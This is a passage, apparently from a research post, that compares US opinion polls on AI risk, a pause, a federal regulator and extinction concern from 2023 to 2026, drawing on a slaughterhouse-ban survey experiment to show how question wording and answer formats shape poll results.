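The public mostly didn't treat the first two concerns as rivals, though some specialists do, arguing that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that are already happening. In 2024, people who agreed more with "ethics over speculation" also tended to agree more with "significant danger" (a correlation of 0.49 on a scale from −1 to 1), even though the ethics statement plays down speculative dangers. Elsey and Moss think both answers reflect a general concern about AI. The 2025 experiment supports this interpretation. Without the comparison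 to speculative dangers, the ethics statement got more agreement and correlated more strongly with "significant danger".

Some people's tendency to agree with whatever statement a survey shows them can't fully explain why these answers were positively correlated, because people who agreed with either risk statement were less likely to agree with acceleration. In 2024, agreement with acceleration had a correlation of −0.34 with "significant danger" and −0.18 with "ethics over speculation".

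The scores are harder to interpret as support for particular policies. In 2024 the statement about danger also mentioned research, regulation and possible pauses, so someone who wanted more research could agree with it while opposing a pause. The acceleration statement contrasted speed with attention to risks, and some people who rejected it may want both faster progress and better safeguards. Removing a similar contrast from the ethics statement raised agreement by 0.4 points. An equal increase would move the acceleration statement's average from −0.3 to just above zero, but Elsey and Moss didn't test that statement without the contrast.

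## How much the answers depend on the question

Earlier polls suggested that about 40% of Americans would ban slaughterhouses. In 2022 Dullaghan asked about a ban more carefully and found that between 8 and 20% supported it. The AI polls of 2023 also asked about policies that most people had hardly considered, so their results could likewise depend on how the questions were asked. Other pollsters' results from that year are fairly close to Rethink Priorities' on a pause, but differ by 15 points on a regulator and by 39 points on whether AI will do more good than harm.

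### The slaughterhouse experiment

The high figures came first from the Sentience Institute, which surveys attitudes to animal farming. In 2017, 43% of its respondents agreed with the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses" (the published figure, 47%, excludes people with no opinion). Norwood and Murray, two researchers who doubted the result, repeated the survey in 2018 and found something similar. Yet only about 1% of Americans are vegetarian, and 97% of the 2017 respondents agreed that eating meat is a personal choice.

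In *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, Dullaghan (2022) doubted that these answers showed real support for a ban. Norwood and Murray had asked the people who agreed whether they knew they couldn't eat meat without slaughterhouses, and 27% said they hadn't known. Dullaghan suspected the true share was higher, because claiming to have understood a question is easier than admitting you didn't.

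He tried a new question with help from Moss, McAuliffe, Elsey and Sleegers. He told people that some members of Congress wanted to make slaughterhouses illegal, which he described as places where farmed animals are killed for meat. He then gave the supporters' argument that killing animals is wrong, and the opponents' argument that people have a right to eat meat and that slaughter can be humane. In July 2022 he surveyed 700 Americans on Prolific and asked a random half to explain their answers. In August and September he surveyed another 2,698 people, all of whom had to explain their answers.

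| Survey | Support for a ban, weighted (95% interval) | Support for a ban, unweighted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| July, no explanation | 20.4% (11.0 to 34.7) | 16.5% (12.9 to 20.8) |
| July, with explanation | 7.9% (4.3 to 14.0) | 11.5% (8.5 to 15.5) |
| August to September, with explanation | 15.7% (13.0 to 18.8) | 16.6% (15.2 to 18.0) |

It isn't clear how much the request for an explanation mattered. In July, support was 5 points lower among people who had to explain, or 12.5 points lower with weighting. Rough calculations give intervals of about 0 to 10 points for the unweighted difference and 0 to 25 for the weighted one. The larger survey then found 15.7% support with the same wording and the same request, about twice July's 7.9%. Dullaghan thinks its many other questions, which were about rodent poisons, may have pushed people towards pro-animal answers.

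The low overall level is more certain. No estimate is above 21%, and the highest upper limit, 34.7%, is below the earlier range's low of 39%. But Dullaghan didn't give a random group the Sentience Institute's original statement. The definition, the arguments, the mention of Congress and the sample all changed at once, so his study can't show which of them lowered support.

An experiment by Britton and Norwood (2022) comes closer to isolating one cause. Dullaghan summarised part of their data in the comments under his study, after skimming the article, he said. About 26% of people agreed with the original statement, but only 18% of a separate group agreed when it continued "and will stop eating meat". Agreeing with the longer version also means promising to stop eating meat, which some supporters of a ban might refuse to do. Even the original statement got much less support than in 2017, so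 wording can't be the only thing that matters.

### Why repeating a poll may not be enough

The Sentience Institute had repeated its survey and found similar support each time. Dullaghan didn't find this reassuring, because these were direct replications, which follow the original procedure as closely as possible. A conceptual replication tests the same finding with a different procedure. He gives the example of people who eat some meat but answer yes to "Are you a vegetarian?" Asking them again would produce the same inflated figure, while asking which meat products they eat would show that they aren't vegetarian.

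Elsey and Moss designed their April 2023 AI poll as a conceptual replication of one by YouGov. If different wordings produce similar results, the finding probably doesn't depend on one pollster's phrasing, but if the results differ, the comparison alone doesn't show which wording is better.

Jacy Reese Anthis, who wrote the Sentience Institute's reports, raised this problem in the comments on Dullaghan's study. He argued that no wording is objectively correct, and said he favoured simple questions partly because they match what readers imagine when they see a result. He also thought the arguments in Dullaghan's survey leaned against a ban, and Dullaghan accepts that the choice of arguments could affect the result. Giving both sides doesn't always produce low support. When the Sentience Institute did so in a 2021 question about banning all animal farming, the average answer was 4.12 on a scale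 from 1 to 6, slightly in favour of a ban.

He replied that 16% support shouldn't make advocates more radical unless they had expected almost no support. He also warned against drawing strong conclusions about other policies, since well-run surveys had produced such different results on this one. He recommended testing each proposal with several messages and comparing it with more moderate proposals.

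Another commenter, yaman, suggested that people associate slaughterhouses with cruelty and want the cruelty to stop, but also want to keep eating meat. If so, the original answers did express a real opinion, but about cruelty rather than a ban. MattBall asked why anyone would look at polls when people reveal their preferences every time they shop. MichaelStJules answered that Americans had voted to ban cages even though they mostly weren't buying cage-free products.

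Sioux Falls, South Dakota, held a real vote on a much narrower proposal in November 2022, and 48% of voters supported a ban on new slaughterhouses within the city. The campaigners reportedly objected only to having one nearby.

### Support for a pause

In early April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity", but didn't mention that anyone disagreed. Support for a six-month pause was 69%. A question like this can create demand effects, where people give the answer they think the pollster wants.

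YouGov tested the wording days later by randomly giving 1,000 people one of three versions. The first had no background, the second repeated the original text, and the third added critics' view that the letter exaggerated the risks and threatened highly beneficial research. In July YouGov also asked about a legally binding pause in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter regulation. The institute's *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes* puts support at about half of voters, and AI Impacts lists the exact figure as 49%.

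| Poll, 2023 | Question | Support | Oppose | Support among people who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Six-month pause, letter's case only | 69% | 13% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7 to 11 April | Six-month pause, no background | 57% | 22% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7 to 11 April | Six-month pause, letter's case only | 61% | 19% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7 to 11 April | Six-month pause, both sides | 60% | 20% | 75% |
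| Elsey and Moss, April | Pause in some AI research, both sides | 51% | 25% | 67% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Legally enforced pause in advanced AI research | 49% | 25% | 66% |

Adding the critics' view barely changed YouGov's result. With only about 330 people per version, the test could easily have missed a true effect of 5 points. But the result makes a drop as large as the one for slaughterhouses look unlikely, at least with those arguments.

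Elsey and Moss suggest that their figure was lower because their question was more neutral. For example, it mentioned only "some" technology leaders instead of more than 1,000. YouGov's experiment makes this explanation less convincing, since 57% supported a pause without hearing about any leaders. The neutral option in Elsey and Moss's question doesn't explain much either, because 24% of their respondents took no side, compared with 20 or 21% in YouGov's experiment. The two companies' panels may simply contain different kinds of people.

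YouGov's original text got 69% support the first time and 61% the second, so something other than wording also affected the results. Before the second pause question, YouGov had asked about nine possible causes of human extinction, which may have influenced the answers. Interest in the letter may also have faded, and some of the difference may be chance.

Legal enforcement doesn't seem to have reduced support for the pause much, although the AI Policy Institute polled voters rather than all adults. A ban on new AI research was less popular. In a March 2023 Public First poll listed by AI Impacts, 24% thought it was a good idea and 48% thought it was a bad one.

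### Support for a regulator

Monmouth University (2023) asked 805 adults by telephone in January whether they would "favor or oppose" a federal agency that regulated AI much as the FDA regulates drugs. It found 55% in favour and 41% opposed, while Elsey and Moss found 70% and 21% in April. Monmouth's margin of error was 5.7 points, too small to explain the difference.

AI Impacts records Elsey and Moss's question as "Do you think AI should be regulated by a federal agency", with the comparison to the FDA in brackets. Some people may have skipped the part in brackets and answered whether AI should be regulated at all. Monmouth put the comparison in the main question. Its interviewers also recorded "don't know" only when people volunteered it, so people without a view were under more pressure to choose. That pressure can't fully explain the difference in opposition between the two polls, because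 even if all 9% of Elsey and Moss's "don't know" group had answered no, opposition in their poll would have been only 30%.

The samples may also affect the answers. In Monmouth's poll, 76% of adults under 35 wanted the agency, but just under half of older adults did. Older people on Prolific may have views about technology that are unusually close to young people's, and weighting by age can't correct for that. Opinion could also have changed between January and April, since GPT-4 and the open letter came out in that period.

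Three other 2023 polls suggest Monmouth's result is the unusual one. Public First asked about an agency like the FDA, while Data for Progress and the AI Policy Institute asked about a federal agency without that comparison.

| Poll, 2023 | In favour | Against | In favour among people who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January | 55% | 41% | 57% |
| Public First, March | 50% | 23% | 68% |
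| Data for Progress, March | 62% | 27% | 70% |
| Elsey and Moss, April | 70% | 21% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 56% | 14% | 80% |

So firm support for a strict regulator may be lower than 70%, but all five polls found more people in favour than against.

### Whether AI will do more good than harm

The polls differ most on AI's overall effect. Monmouth University found that 9% of respondents expected more good than harm, compared with 48% in Elsey and Moss's poll. Monmouth offered three answers: more good, more harm or about equal amounts. Elsey and Moss offered more gradations, so slightly optimistic respondents didn't have to choose between "equal" and a clear "more good than harm".

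This explains at most part of the gap. The middle answer was chosen by 46% in Monmouth's poll and 19% in Elsey and Moss's. Even if those 27 points had all gone to "more good", Monmouth's figure would have risen only from 9% to 36%.

Monmouth also described AI as computers that can "think for themselves" and asked what would happen if scientists "really were able to" build it. Elsey and Moss point out that this wording may make people think of hostile machines. A real change in opinion is unlikely to explain the difference, because Monmouth's figures had hardly changed since 2015, when 11% expected more good than harm.

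The 48% looks high compared with other polls. A June 2023 YouGov poll listed by AI Impacts found that 29% expected AI to have positive effects on society and 35% expected negative ones. Elsey and Moss's result is therefore weak evidence that Americans were optimistic about AI.

### Questions about extinction

The CAIS statement allows a simpler comparison, because three polls in 2023 used the same sentence. Agreement was 59% in Rethink Priorities' June poll and 55% in a YouGov poll that month, but 70% in the AI Policy Institute's July poll of voters. YouGov also ran the July poll, so the choice of polling company doesn't explain the 15-point gap between its two results. The gap might come from polling voters rather than all adults, or from the surrounding questions.

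Estimates of the probability of extinction are even less stable. Public First asked about the next hundred years, offered six options and got a median of 1%, the third-lowest option. Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage by 2100 and got a median of 15%. The time spans are too similar to explain a fifteenfold difference, so the answer format probably explains it.

YouGov also got logically inconsistent answers in April 2023. It found that 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction in general, but 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. Anyone worried about nuclear extinction should be at least as worried about extinction from any cause. Naming a specific danger probably raises reported concern by making the danger easier to imagine.

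### Pollsters that want a particular policy

The AI Policy Institute says openly in its 2023 release that AI needs an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that the institute wants to pressure lawmakers to act. AI Impacts warns that Rethink Priorities, Public First and Data for Progress may have agendas. It adds that Rethink Priorities may decide whether to release a survey based on the results. Readers can't detect that kind of bias by checking a published question.

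The pollsters' aims don't predict the results very well. The AI Policy Institute reported the highest agreement with the CAIS statement but the lowest support for a pause, perhaps because its pause question asked about legal enforcement.

### The picture in 2026

Demand for regulation was still high in 2026. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens in spring whether AI should be more or less regulated, and 48% chose "much more" and 27% "somewhat more". The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults in June and July whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 68% said "too little". That was up from 65% in February and March, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

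Concern about extinction has barely changed. In April 2023, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the possibility that AI will end the human race, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. When it asked the same question in spring 2026, the figures were 18% and 27%. This is consistent with the growing worry about AI in the Rethink Priorities and Pew surveys if the increase was about things like jobs and fake videos, not extinction.

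The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much support can depend on the alternative. It asked 1,007 likely voters in June about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which is close to an open-ended pause. The ban won by 63% to 17% against no regulation, but lost by 21% to 66% against mandatory safety standards. Many people evidently chose the ban to avoid having no rules. The 2023 pause questions didn't offer safety standards as an alternative, so some of the 51% who supported a pause may have preferred regulated progress.

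The AI Policy Institute emphasises that support for oversight stayed between 59% and 78% across eight questions. But those questions covered different proposals, so they don't show how wording affects support for any one of them. The 78% came from a question that offered mandatory standards or an alternative that left users responsible for any illegal activity and put no requirements on companies, which probably made the standards look better.

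The gap between the parties also varies with the question. When the alternative was no regulation, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans supported mandatory standards. In Annenberg's survey, 80% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Annenberg's respondents were judging the government's record, and Republicans may be reluctant to criticise a Republican administration.

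Support for blocking state AI laws also varied with the question. YouGov found 31% in support when it asked about that policy alone. The AI Policy Institute found 16% when it also offered the option of letting states regulate until Congress acts, a compromise that half of voters chose.

AI was still a low political priority for most people. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. This means that roughly 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else, so expecting extinction apparently made hardly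 any difference to whether people treated AI as a political priority.

Some of them may feel that nothing can be done, or that other problems are more urgent. Jain argues that the danger remains theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. Either way, a belief that affects people's priorities so little doesn't help much in predicting how they would vote.

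### Whether the slaughterhouse result applies to AI

None of these pollsters tried Dullaghan's experiment on AI policy questions, so it is an inference that support for a pause or a regulator would also shrink if people had to explain their views. In August 2023, Rethink Priorities did ask people to explain their views on the CAIS statement, but everyone had to do so, which left no comparison group.

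The inference is weakest for the pause. Elsey and Moss had already given respondents arguments on both sides, and YouGov found almost no effect from adding critics' arguments. A slaughterhouse ban would also take away something nearly all Americans buy, while most people would have noticed little loss from a pause in 2023. The inference is stronger for the regulator and the CAIS statement, since Rethink Priorities gave no opposing arguments for either. People might want AI companies to be careful without wanting an agency that can keep products off the market, much as yaman thought people wanted to end cruelty but keep eating meat.

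Elsey and Moss called their April results preliminary and wanted more work to rule out pseudo-opinions, which are answers people make up on the spot. One possible remedy is to inform people first, as the Program for Public Consultation did in its *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which briefed 3,610 registered voters on AI before asking them about regulation. But respondents who have just been briefed no longer represent the wider public.

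Asking the same people twice is another check, because made-up answers should vary a lot between interviews. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart. Their answers about AI's future impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.66, for how often they said they used AI, which is a question of fact. So by 2026, most people weren't choosing their general view of AI at random. Annenberg didn't publish the correlation for its question on regulation, and people can be consistently uneasy about AI without having a settled opinion on a pause or a new agency.
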